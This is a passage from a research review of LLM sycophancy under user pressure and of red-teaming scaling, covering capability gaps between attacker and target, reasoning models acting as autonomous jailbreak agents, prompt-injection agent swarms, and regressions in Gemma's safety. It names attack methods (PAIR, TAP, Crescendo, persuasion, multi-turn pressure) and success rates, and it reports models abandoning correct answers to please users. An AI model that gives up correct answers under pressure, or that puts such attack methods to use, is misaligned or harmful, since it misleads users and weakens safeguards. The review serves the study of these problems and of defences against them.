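The tuned model moved further under pressure than the base model but kept the right answer because it started with a larger margin. Its final margin is 4 higher than the base model's. De Marez and colleagues split this difference into a gain of 6 from the larger starting margin and a loss of 2 from greater sensitivity to pressure. Tuning made the model easier to push, though someone who looked only at whether the answers flipped would probably conclude the opposite.

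A larger margin prevents the model from flipping its answer only if the margin grows by a larger factor than the shift does. If training multiplied every difference in log-probability by four, for example, the base model would have a margin of 8 and a shift of −12, and it would still flip.

### Size and tuning in 56 models

The experiment covered 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question came with five plausible false answers, which the models saw one at a time next to the true answer. The researchers kept only the cases where a model preferred the true answer without pressure and had also produced it at least once in 20 attempts at the open-ended question. For the typical question they kept, the model had produced the true answer in 19 of the 20 attempts.

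Eight of the 13 conditions push a particular false answer. The other five are controls, such as a user who claims to be a professor but favours neither answer.

| Pressure towards the false answer | Share of trials that flipped |
|---|---|
| An expert supports it | 55% |
| A random person supports it | 46% |
| The user believes it (four levels, from very unsure to very sure) | 17%, 24%, 34%, 47% |
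| The user offers a reward for it | 33% |
| Most people support it | 21% |
| Controls | under 1% each |

De Marez and colleagues compared models by each one's highest flip rate across the types of pressure tested. On this measure, the tuned version was more robust than its base version in 17 of 23 pairs matched by family and size. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3 14B. Among pairs above 7 billion parameters, the tuned models' advantage was too consistent to attribute to chance. Below that size there was no reliable advantage, and where tuning did harm, it raised the highest flip rate by a median of 42 percentage points, compared with a median reduction of 9 points where it helped.

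On questions that both versions of a model answered correctly without pressure, tuning cut the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%. The median margin rose by 10.75, but the sensitivity term was −2.67, meaning pressure moved the tuned models further, as in the invented example. Some of this is only a change of scale, because the tuned models' margins were spread 3.9 times as widely. In units of each model's own spread, the tuned models' margin was still clearly larger (by 1.10 units), but the difference in sensitivity was 0.15 units and could easily be zero. Tuning mostly increased the models' margin for the correct answer, and there's no clear evidence that it made them less sensitive to pressure.

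The benefit of tuning also depended on the kind of pressure. Tuning cut flips by 9.1 points when the user stated a belief and by 6.3 points when the pressure came from an authority or a majority, but by only 0.7 points when the user offered a reward. The typical answer also became safer from flipping when the user offered a reward, but flips depend on the answers closest to the boundary, where tuning prevented 327 flips and caused 301 new ones.

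Size had different effects on base and tuned models. From the smallest to the largest model in a family, the median margin grew by 7.68 in tuned models and by 2.88 in base models. The larger tuned models were also less sensitive to pressure (by 1.44), whereas the larger base models were slightly more sensitive (by 0.85). Flip rates fell with size among tuned models, even among answers of similar difficulty for each model, but showed no clear trend among base models. Claiming that an expert backs the wrong answer worked less well on the larger tuned models, although the common account would predict that such pressure in ordinary language works better on stronger models.

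The researchers also suggest that training a model to be less overconfident may shrink the margins that protect its correct answers, so a better calibrated model could be more sycophantic. Nobody has tested this using the experiment's own measures.

The design limits what we can conclude. The models chose between two options, with no chance to reason, hedge or explain. The comparison of tuned and base versions has 28,704 paired observations, but they come from only 87 questions. The 7-point fall in the flip rate is reliable across new samples of questions (95% interval 5.2 to 8.9), but not across new samples of model pairs, because tuning lowered the rate in some pairs and raised it in others. We also can't tell from this experiment which part of post-training enlarged the margins.

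Yao and colleagues found less benefit from size. They tested base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 at four sizes from 7 to 72 billion. The base models' typical lead for their preferred answer stayed between 2 and 5 at every size, and a user's plain claim moved larger models at least as much as smaller ones. The base Llama model with 70 billion parameters was less firm than the tuned one with 8 billion.

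The two studies may cover different parts of the same curve, since many of the models De Marez and colleagues tested had well under 7 billion parameters. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) gives some support to this reading. Across 14 tuned models and 42,608 short-answer factual questions, larger models gave up correct answers less often, but most of the improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters. The results also fit the idea of a margin, since wrong opinions overturned 43% of correct answers to the hardest geography questions and 11% of those to the easiest.

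A model that is firmer under pressure also holds on to its wrong answers. In the same tests, larger models were no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user suggested a different wrong answer. In most model families, though, larger models were more willing to accept a correct suggestion.

### Who makes the claim

Seo and colleagues report that citing an unnamed expert in the prompt lowered accuracy by 16 points, the second-largest drop among their 21 framings. When users called themselves experts, accuracy changed by at most 2 points. These results are consistent with the 55% flip rate for experts, because the expert in that experiment was also a third party cited in the prompt.

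The framing that lowered accuracy the most, from 57% to 28%, presented the wrong answer as something that the user and the model both believed. The researchers warn that a model asked what "we" think may take this as a request to report the shared view, in which case it hasn't changed its own answer.

Yao and colleagues found that 7- and 8-billion-parameter models gave more weight to a user who insisted than to a professor. As models grew, the professor's influence increased relative to that of a user who made a plain claim, and exceeded it in the larger Qwen 2.5 models. A sentence that mentioned one of the options without recommending it produced between half and all of the professor's effect. Some apparent deference may therefore be a simpler reaction to seeing an answer repeated. De Marez and colleagues can't distinguish deference from this reaction, because none of their controls singled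 out the false answer.

### Opinions and facts

In the best-known early study, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's models a short biography of a user, followed by a question about politics, philosophy or language-processing research. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, more often chose the answer that matched the user's views. Large pretrained models already did this, and reinforcement learning from human feedback didn't remove the tendency. The trend may not hold for all base models. Yao and colleagues cite a rerun of the language-processing questions on OpenAI's base models that showed little or no sycophancy.

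In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023; a different group from the one that wrote *Jailbroken*) put the same three sets of questions to Google's PaLM models. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning increased agreement at every size, including by 26.0% in the smallest model. The researchers suggest that the models may never have learned from the tuning data to distinguish a user's opinions from a user's instructions.

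Differences in the margin between tests explain much of the disagreement about size. Political questions have no true answer, and when Wei and colleagues removed the biography, the models had no preference for the options that would have suited the user. The margin was therefore close to zero on average, and even a small push could decide the answer. Greater knowledge doesn't help here, but as Wei and colleagues point out, a larger model may be better at working out which option a person with this biography would choose. On a factual question, greater knowledge gives the true answer a larger lead. Greater ability can therefore make a model more agreeable about politics but less so about geography.

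This explanation doesn't cover everything. Wei and colleagues also tested 2,500 absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest tuned model rejected nearly every sum when asked neutrally, but models of every size tended to agree with a sum when a user introduced as a mathematics professor agreed with it. The models may have preferred the correct answer by less than their accuracy suggests, since a model that gives the correct answer only a slightly higher probability on every question still scores 100%. Or the tuned models may have treated the professor's view as something to follow.

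A little extra training mostly fixed the problem. Wei and colleagues trained the models for 1,000 steps on claims whose truth didn't depend on the user's beliefs, leaving out any claim that the model couldn't judge for itself. The larger models then rejected the sums almost perfectly, whatever the professor said, but the 8-billion-parameter model began agreeing with every sum. On the opinion questions, the same training reduced agreement by 4.7% to 10.0%.

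Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested the effect of pressure on both opinions and facts. They asked frontier models to judge 240 short moral stories and gave six of the models arithmetic questions as well. They compared each reply under pressure with a reply to the same conversation without it. On the moral stories, the effect of pressure was about 40 points larger when the model's own verdicts had varied than when they had always been the same, as we'd expect if the margin matters.

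GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash fit the distinction between opinions and facts very well. A fairly confident user shifted their answers a great deal on the moral stories they were unsure about, but barely at all on arithmetic. Claude Haiku 4.5 doesn't fit the distinction, because it changed its arithmetic answers 68 to 75 points more often under the same pressure than under none. Its average change on the moral stories was only 13 points, but it was sure about most of those stories, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Whether a question has a true answer explains part of the pattern but doesn't predict how a given model will behave.

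### Objections after the answer

De Marez and colleagues put the pressure in the same prompt as the question. In ordinary use, people often object after the model has answered, and a large margin may not protect against these later objections.

Yao and colleagues placed the same sentence, in which the user says what they think the answer is, either before the question or after the model's answer. When it came before the question, tuned models followed it to a wrong answer on 12% to 52% of the questions they would otherwise have got right. When it came after the model's answer, they followed it on 61% to 100%, and being confident in the original answer no longer helped most models much to resist. The tuned OLMo 2 models gave up even the most confident fifth of their answers every time, whereas Qwen 2.5 Instruct gave up only about a quarter of that fifth, so tuning doesn't inevitably cause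 this weakness.

Tuned models also gave way to a bare objection, which gives no reason and names no other answer. They dropped more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. The base models mostly kept their answers, but Yao and colleagues cite Genadi and colleagues (2026), who found that base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters gave way to a bare objection about half the time. No single stage of training seems to be responsible. In Tulu 3, the tendency to give way was strongest after training on example responses, and preference training then reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage.

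Stating an opinion and disputing an answer give unrelated rankings of today's models by how often they change their verdicts. Across ten of the models that Huang and Zhang tested on the moral stories, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. The table shows how much more often each model changed its verdict under pressure than without it, in percentage points.

| Model | User is fairly confident of the opposite view | User mildly disputes the answer |
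|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Sonnet 4.6 would look almost immune to social pressure in a test that used only stated opinions, as would Sonnet 5 in one that used only disputes. The rankings from the two kinds of test were closer when the models had to answer yes or no, but the pressure then also made the models more likely to say "no" regardless of the question.

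*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) reports a related change during training. In one model lineage, the base model gave way to opinions and to challenges on largely the same moral stories, with a correlation of 0.83. After instruction tuning, the correlation was between 0.34 and 0.37. But most of the base model's overlap came from how it answered without any pressure. With that removed, the correlation fell only from 0.42 to between 0.30 and 0.35.

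Some changed answers are improvements. On arithmetic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pressure by redoing the calculation, and it changed wrong answers far more often than correct ones. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated an opinion, it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. Both models look sycophantic if we count only how often they changed their answers.

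The usual explanation for why tuning teaches models to give in to users is that human raters reward agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this on three datasets of human preferences and found only a weak effect. In the dataset with the strongest effect, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the dataset with the weakest, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often largest when the user was right and agreeing was appropriate.

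A weak signal might still matter if training amplifies it, and developers increasingly use language models as judges during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote grading instructions around values such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they were likely to favour agreement. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the resulting grades. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than a version trained on grades from instructions that played those values down. The effect is small given that choice of values, and it comes from a single small model.

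### Long conversations and agents

A single objection is a mild test, because a determined user can keep arguing. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a mistaken user who never concedes and brings a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 opening questions assumed a false claim, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and the other half assumed a stereotype. *SPINE* counted a model as collapsed if it endorsed the false claim or the stereotype as generally true.

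| Model | False facts, within 5 and 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 and 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25%, 65% | 0%, 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42%, 74% | 9%, 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50%, 92% | 30%, 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51%, 97% | 41%, 62% |

As with repeated jailbreak attempts, these rates can only rise with the number of turns, so only the size of the increase is informative. The figures for false facts also include between 2% and 8% of questions on which the model didn't know the correct fact. Claude Sonnet 5 was both the judge and one of the models under test, although a human reviewer agreed with 88 of 100 sampled verdicts.

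The simulated user's skill strongly affected how often the model collapsed. On false facts, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed within five turns in 20% of conversations when the user followed a fixed script, compared with 50% when the user adapted. Replacing Sonnet 5 with the smaller Haiku 4.5 as the simulated user lowered the rate after 25 turns from 92% to 75%. Emotional appeals weakened the model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them, about twice the rate for logical arguments. But the simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so emotional appeals may have come when the model was already wavering.

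All four models resisted pressure better on stereotypes than on facts, the opposite of what we'd expect if opinions were simply easier to shift. Tang and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which explicitly penalises endorsing stereotypes, while nothing comparable teaches a model to defend a fact against a persistent user. That is plausible, but the criterion for collapse was also narrow. Some replies advised the user to act on a stereotype without endorsing it, and these didn't count as collapse.

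Where the researchers could read a model's reasoning at the point it gave in to social pressure, the reasoning still included the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. This doesn't show how strongly the model still favoured the right answer, but it makes simple ignorance an unlikely explanation for most of these failures.

Assistants that remember their users may agree too readily even before a user objects to an answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. Long neutral text in the same place slightly reduced it, so the length of the prompt didn't cause the increase.

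There is much less evidence on agents. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six older models whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or invented, then had a user contradict every answer. The models abandoned a correct answer in 13% to 27.5% of trials. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did so in 18% of trials, against 13% for GPT-4.1, which Jittham cites as evidence that more capable models sometimes give in more often. But o3 also got more answers right at first, and as a share of those initially correct answers, the rates are 24% for o3 and 23% for GPT-4.1. In the Anthropic and DeepSeek pairs, the reasoning model did clearly better.

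The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its counts of answers lost and gained under pressure imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points on average, but it reports a fall of 6.3. The models had no tools and no task to carry out, so the test only covers repeated questioning. It is still unknown whether an agent would abandon a correct result midway through a task because its user objected.

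## The difference in capability between attacker and target

In *SPINE*, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in less often when a smaller model played the mistaken user, although DeepSeek itself had not changed. In automated jailbreaks, a language model usually writes the attack, so the success rate also depends on both the attacker and the target. Comparing targets can therefore mislead if the attacker changes too.

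*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) varied both the attacker and the target, testing more than 600 pairs drawn from 22 open attackers and 29 targets. The attackers had their refusals removed so that unwillingness to attack wouldn't be mistaken for a lack of skill. The targets were the ordinary versions of the same open models, plus some closed models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

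The attackers used four methods that produce readable prompts: PAIR, TAP, a version of Zeng and colleagues' persuasion attack, and Crescendo, which starts with harmless messages and moves towards the harmful request over several turns. The researchers tested some pairs of attacker and target with only some of the methods, mainly because of cost. Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and counted as successful on a request if any attempt succeeded. For each pair, the researchers kept the result of the most successful method.

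The study measured models' general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score. More capable targets were harder to break: the highest success rate against a target fell slowly as target scores rose to about 0.62, the strongest attacker's score, and quickly above that.

Attackers' scores on a multiple-choice exam correlated more strongly with attack skill in social sciences such as psychology than in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers may rely on psychological insight. But models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others, so all the correlations were high. The exam also doesn't measure persuasion directly.

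The three Llama 2 chat models and Llama 3 8B resisted attacks far more than their capability scores would predict. Llama 2 was known to refuse even some harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B appears to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

### From exam scores to a predicted success rate

The researchers needed a measure of the gap that works at both ends of the scale. Improving from 0.20 to 0.30 removes one in eight of a model's errors, while improving from 0.89 to 0.99 removes ten in eleven, yet the raw difference is 0.10 in both cases. They therefore transform each score s with logit(s) = log(s ÷ (1 − s)), using natural logarithms, and define

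capability gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

The gap is zero when the two scores are equal and negative when the target is more capable. For each target, they fitted a straight line relating the gap to the logit of the success rate. Their forecast uses what they describe as the median line across targets, leaving out the four early Llama models:

logit(success) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

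An attacker that scores 0.898, the value Panfilov and colleagues assume for a human, has a logit of 2.18. A target that scores 0.80 has a logit of 1.39. The gap is 0.79, so the right-hand side is about 0.57, which corresponds to a success rate of 64%.

| Target's score | Capability gap | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 64% |
| 0.898 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.95 | −0.77 | 11% |

The constant, −0.79 here, sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable, and it varies widely between targets. The paper's fits for individual targets, which use PAIR, Crescendo and plain requests, give −4.15 for Llama 2 7B and 2.98 for Qwen 2.5 32B. An equally capable attacker would therefore succeed on about 2% of requests to the first and 95% of requests to the second. Exam scores don't explain this gap, much of which probably comes from differences in safety training.

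The forecast's constant is also hard to reconcile with these fits. Without the four early Llama models, the paper's table lists 23 targets, and only four of them have a negative constant. The median constant is 1.23 and the median slope is 1.45. Including the other two methods should raise these constants, so it wouldn't explain the difference. A line with the median values would give success rates of 91%, 77% and 53% for the three targets above. Predicted success would still fall as the target's lead grew, but an attacker would still succeed on about half of requests to a much more capable model.

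### Harder to attack or easier to persuade

Zeng and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be easier to persuade. The same data can show this pattern and also show that stronger targets are harder to break, if attackers improve along with targets. The figures below apply the forecast line to invented exam scores.

| | Older target (0.50) | Newer target (0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Older attacker (0.50) | 31% | 9% |
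| Newer attacker (0.80) | 83% | 54% |

With either attacker held fixed, the newer target is harder to break. A researcher who always uses the latest attacker would still see success rise from 31% to 54%, entirely because the newer attacker is stronger, and might wrongly conclude that newer models are easier to persuade.

This can't account for the tiny difference that Zeng and colleagues found between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because both models faced the same attacker.

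Researchers could separate the two effects by running every attacker against every target with the same methods, number of attempts and judge, and then comparing targets that faced the same attacker. The targets should also come from one family, so that differences in safety training aren't mistaken for differences in capability. Panfilov and colleagues' individual fits allow a rough version of this comparison. The table gives the success rates those fits imply for a weak attacker and for one as strong as the best in the study.

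| Target | Target's score | Attacker scoring 0.31 | Attacker scoring 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.16 | 90% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 82% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.63 | 52% | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.17 | 38% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 26% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 40% | 85% |

Larger Qwen models resisted the weak attacker much better, but the strong attacker broke nearly everything at every size. The Llama models showed no steady trend against either attacker, and the strong attacker broke the largest one most easily. Greater ability therefore protected models unevenly within these families. The steep fall in attack success among closed models may be due as much to their developers' safety work as to the models' ability.

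This is not visible in the formula because each line describes a single target, whose score never changes. The slope therefore measures only how much a better attacker helps. The formula assumes that a better target hurts the attacker by the same amount, but the constants mostly rise with target size in both families, which cancels part or all of that effect. These are fitted values, and success rates close to 100% can make real differences between targets hard to see.

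These rates also don't measure persuasion on its own, because the fits behind them exclude the persuasion attack. In the wider study, that attack was the least effective of the four methods overall, although it did comparatively well against the better-defended targets. To test Zeng and colleagues' suggestion, a study would need to run the same grid with persuasive requests alone, using plain requests as a control.

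### Reasoning models as attackers

The attackers in that study were ordinary chat models, whereas Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, used four reasoning models, which can plan in private before each message. Each attacker got general instructions and held ten-turn conversations with nine targets, covering 70 harmful requests. DeepSeek R1 got at least one target to give a reply with the maximum harm score on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%.

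Qwen3 235B's failures don't seem to come from a lack of general ability. It often revealed its plan to the target, and it sometimes dropped its role as the attacker and tried to prevent the jailbreak. The targets also differed in ways that ability doesn't explain well. Llama 3.1 70B gave a reply with the highest harm score on 33% of the requests, and o4-mini, a newer reasoning model, did so on 34%. The rate was 3% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 90% for DeepSeek V3.

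A larger test from Google DeepMind comes close to the grid needed to answer the persuasion question, but it covers prompt injection. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had four Gemini models attack seven targets in 100 simulated tasks. Sixteen copies of the attacker worked in eight teams, tested their injections on the target and shared notes. Each injection had to make the target call an unrelated but harmless tool, so the target could not rely on recognising harm. The researchers switched off Gemini's external defences. The table shows the share of tasks on which each attacker succeeded within 150 queries.

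| Target | 3.6 Flash attacks | 3.7 Flash attacks | 3.8 Flash attacks | 4 Argon attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% |

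Gemini 4 Argon was the best attacker against every target and also the hardest target, which fits Panfilov and colleagues' two main findings. But the capability gap can't explain all the results in the table. The gap is zero when a model attacks itself, yet self-attacks succeeded 83%, 18%, 27% and 13% of the time. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash do well on standard tests of ability, but even the weakest attacker broke them more than 90% of the time. How a developer trains a model to treat outside instructions seems to matter more than the model's general ability.

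Argon's resistance also depended on how many queries the attacker was allowed. When the limit rose from 150 to 320, Argon's success rate in attacking itself rose from 13% to 34%.

Attack skill in this study roughly followed scores on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Panfilov and colleagues instead found a link with performance in social science. Prompt injection may depend more on making an instruction look like a technical step, but this study compared only five attackers.

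Training can also improve attack skill separately from general ability. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5.5 at OpenAI to attack a varied set of models while those models trained to resist. The attacker earned a reward for a valid attack, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. On ten data-theft tasks, the resulting model, GPT-Red, and the original GPT-5.5 progressed similarly at first, but GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder tasks while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

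Panfilov and colleagues warned that their framework might miss this kind of jump, because it uses an exam score as a proxy for attack skill. But the defender can benefit from the same training. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red then succeeded against it in less than 4% of attempts.

### Whether human red-teamers will lose effectiveness

Panfilov and colleagues predict from their line that people will become less effective at red-teaming as models surpass them in ability. This prediction depends heavily on the score of 0.898 they use to represent a human, and they give no source for it. If the human score were 0.80, predicted success against a target scoring 0.898 would fall from 31% to 10%. An exam score is also a poor guide to a person's skill at attacking models, since someone who knows little physics or law may still be very good at it.

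The forecast also extrapolates well beyond the data. The best attacker scored 0.62, so none came near the assumed human score, and every closed target was more capable than all the attackers it faced. At least one result suggests that weak attackers don't become harmless. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, open attacker models with 27 and 32 billion parameters still jailbroke each of the three Claude models some of the time.

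People have now attacked models that score above 0.898. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that frontier models score above 90% on exams like MMLU-Pro. In its public contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against all 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, failed in 0.5% of attempts, but it failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant, failed at least once in all 37. More capable models failed slightly less often, but the correlation was −0.31 and could easily be due to chance. These rates are not a direct test of the forecast's exact numbers, because the contest used prompt injections and allowed far more than 25 attempts per scenario.

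The forecast leaves out learning and teamwork. The four attack methods start afresh on each request, whereas people reuse what worked. In the contest, successes against several models came faster at certain points, possibly because participants had found an effective approach and applied it elsewhere. A few skilled people also had a large influence. Four of the five most reusable groups of attacks each came from a single person.

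Kurakin and colleagues measured how much this kind of learning can help. Argon succeeded on 65% of tasks when it attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without stored strategies, and on 95% when it could save successful strategies and reuse them on later tasks. For the weaker 3.8 Flash as attacker, the same change raised success from 9% to 39%. A forecast based on attackers that never learn will therefore probably underestimate a human team, though automated attackers can learn in the same way.

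Comparisons between people and models also depend on which people are included. On scenarios from the same contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target, Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, given a single attack and no access to the target, about matched the average human success rate. GPT-Red did much better than both. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open contests attract many beginners, so the average can make human attackers look weak, and that an attempt takes far more effort for a person than for a program. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find new kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't.

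Old human attacks stop working on newer models. GPT-5.6 resisted all the contest attacks that OpenAI replayed against it, and Kurakin and colleagues report success rates below 1% for such attacks on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But people can't adapt to the new model in a replay, so these results are weak evidence of how well their fresh attempts would work.

Expert testers provide better evidence on this point. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. But for biological misuse, the time experts needed to find them rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies says the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models.

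Human red-teaming has therefore become much slower against some models, a change in the direction that Panfilov and colleagues predicted. Davies attributes the change to investment in safety engineering, and reports that capability scores account for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). If that is right, human red-teamers will find well-defended models increasingly hard to break, but they won't lose effectiveness simply because models become more capable than humans. A model as capable as Kimi K3 may remain easy to break if its developer has done less to protect it.

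## How weaknesses change from one release to the next

Developers usually change a model's data, safety training, filters and refusal policy together, so a difference in attack success between two releases has no single cause.

Even a single version can change after its release. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When the model returned to service in July after US export controls, it had a new filter that blocked the jailbreak technique behind those controls in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% because the filters were stopping too many harmless ones, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Tests of Fable 5 run in June, July and August could therefore have produced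 different results, even though Anthropic had not released a new model.

### The model and the safeguards around it

Anthropic describes the safeguards on Fable 5 as separate AI systems that accompany the model and block dangerous uses. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is the same model with the safeguards lifted in some areas, for a small group of approved organisations. On some topics, Fable 5's safeguards pass the user's query to an older model, Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Someone who tests Fable 5 on those topics may therefore be reading Opus 4.8's replies. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the current pair, released in November, also share one underlying model.

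A harmful reply reaches the user only if the model writes it and the safeguards miss it, so

failure rate of the service = P(model complies) × P(safeguards miss the reply, given that the model complied).

Suppose an old release complies with 10% of attacks and its filter misses half of the harmful replies, so 5% of attacks succeed. If the next release complies with 20% of attacks but its filter misses only 10% of the harmful replies, 2% succeed. The service is then safer even though the model is less safe. The change in the model matters to customers who get it with fewer safeguards, and it would matter to everyone if the developer later loosened the filter.

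### Four generations of Gemma

Researchers can run an open model's weights directly, without a company's filter. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Google's Gemma models this way. A program took harmful requests from HarmBench, varied their framing and encoding over 200 rounds of 50 attacks, and stored the best attack it found for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. The success rate is the share of stored attacks that drew a harmful reply, as judged by Llama 3.1 8B. Mitra ran the program on each model with three different random seeds.

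| | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved attacks, average of three runs | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Evolved attacks on cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Evolved attacks on misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Plain requests, one run | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 was easier to break than either Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. Across all runs, the lowest rate for Gemma 3 was 32.9%, above the highest rates for Gemma 2 (30.6%) and Gemma 4 (14.8%).

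The difference still isn't statistically significant, because three runs per model are too few for any difference to reach significance. A permutation test measures how often chance alone would separate the runs this well. Of the 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, two separate the high results from the low ones completely, one in each direction. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With four runs per model, the minimum would be 2/70, or about 0.03. The first version of the paper reported p-values of about 0.03, but Mitra traced them to a programming error and withdrew them in November 2026.

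More runs would show whether this search reliably does better against these particular weights, but they would not isolate the effect of generation, because there is only one model per generation and the four models also differ in size.

Gemma 3 also did worse than Gemma 2 on plain requests, giving harmful replies to about 45 of 400 compared with about 21. That gap would be unlikely to arise by chance if the requests were independent. By Pal's odds multiplier, the attacks in the table multiplied the odds of success by about 5 on Gemma 1, by 4 on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and by 3 on Gemma 4. This comparison is rough because one rate counts stored attacks and the other counts requests. But it suggests that Gemma 3 had become more likely to answer harmful requests in any form, and that attacks raised the odds by no larger a factor than before.

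Mitra suspects that adding image input to Gemma 3 disturbed its safety training. Image input can't always cause this damage, since Gemma 4 also reads images. Changes to the training data or the safety training could equally explain the rise. So could greater ability, since a more capable model might have more harmful replies for the search to find. The Llama family also got worse, as its later models lacked the unusual resistance of the early ones.

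The figures for single types of harm are less reliable than the averages. Cybercrime attacks on Gemma 2 succeeded 11.1%, 80.6% and 50.0% of the time in the three runs. A larger judge, Llama 3.1 70B, also confirmed only 34 of the 46 replies that the first judge had marked as harmful. Their agreement beyond chance was weak (0.15, where 1 is perfect), although that measure tends to be low when nearly every reply in the sample has the same label.

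### Whether old attacks still work

Mitra also replayed each model's stored attacks on the other three generations, and between 1.4% and 7.9% of them drew a harmful reply. Attacks that were evolved on Gemma 3 succeeded 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, so at most about 7% of the attacks that had worked on Gemma 3 still worked on Gemma 4.

The stored attacks seem to have been fitted closely to one model, so their poor transfer to newer models doesn't prove that each release fixed the old weaknesses. They also transferred poorly from newer models to older ones, which fixes in later releases can't explain. A fresh search against Gemma 4 succeeded five times as often as replaying the attacks from Gemma 3. The stored attacks did worse on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 than plain requests with no attack, though the mix of requests was different.

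The first version of the paper reached a very different result because it counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, even though most of those replies were harmless. By that measure, 44% to 46% of replayed attacks worked on Gemma 3 and 14% to 18% worked on Gemma 4.

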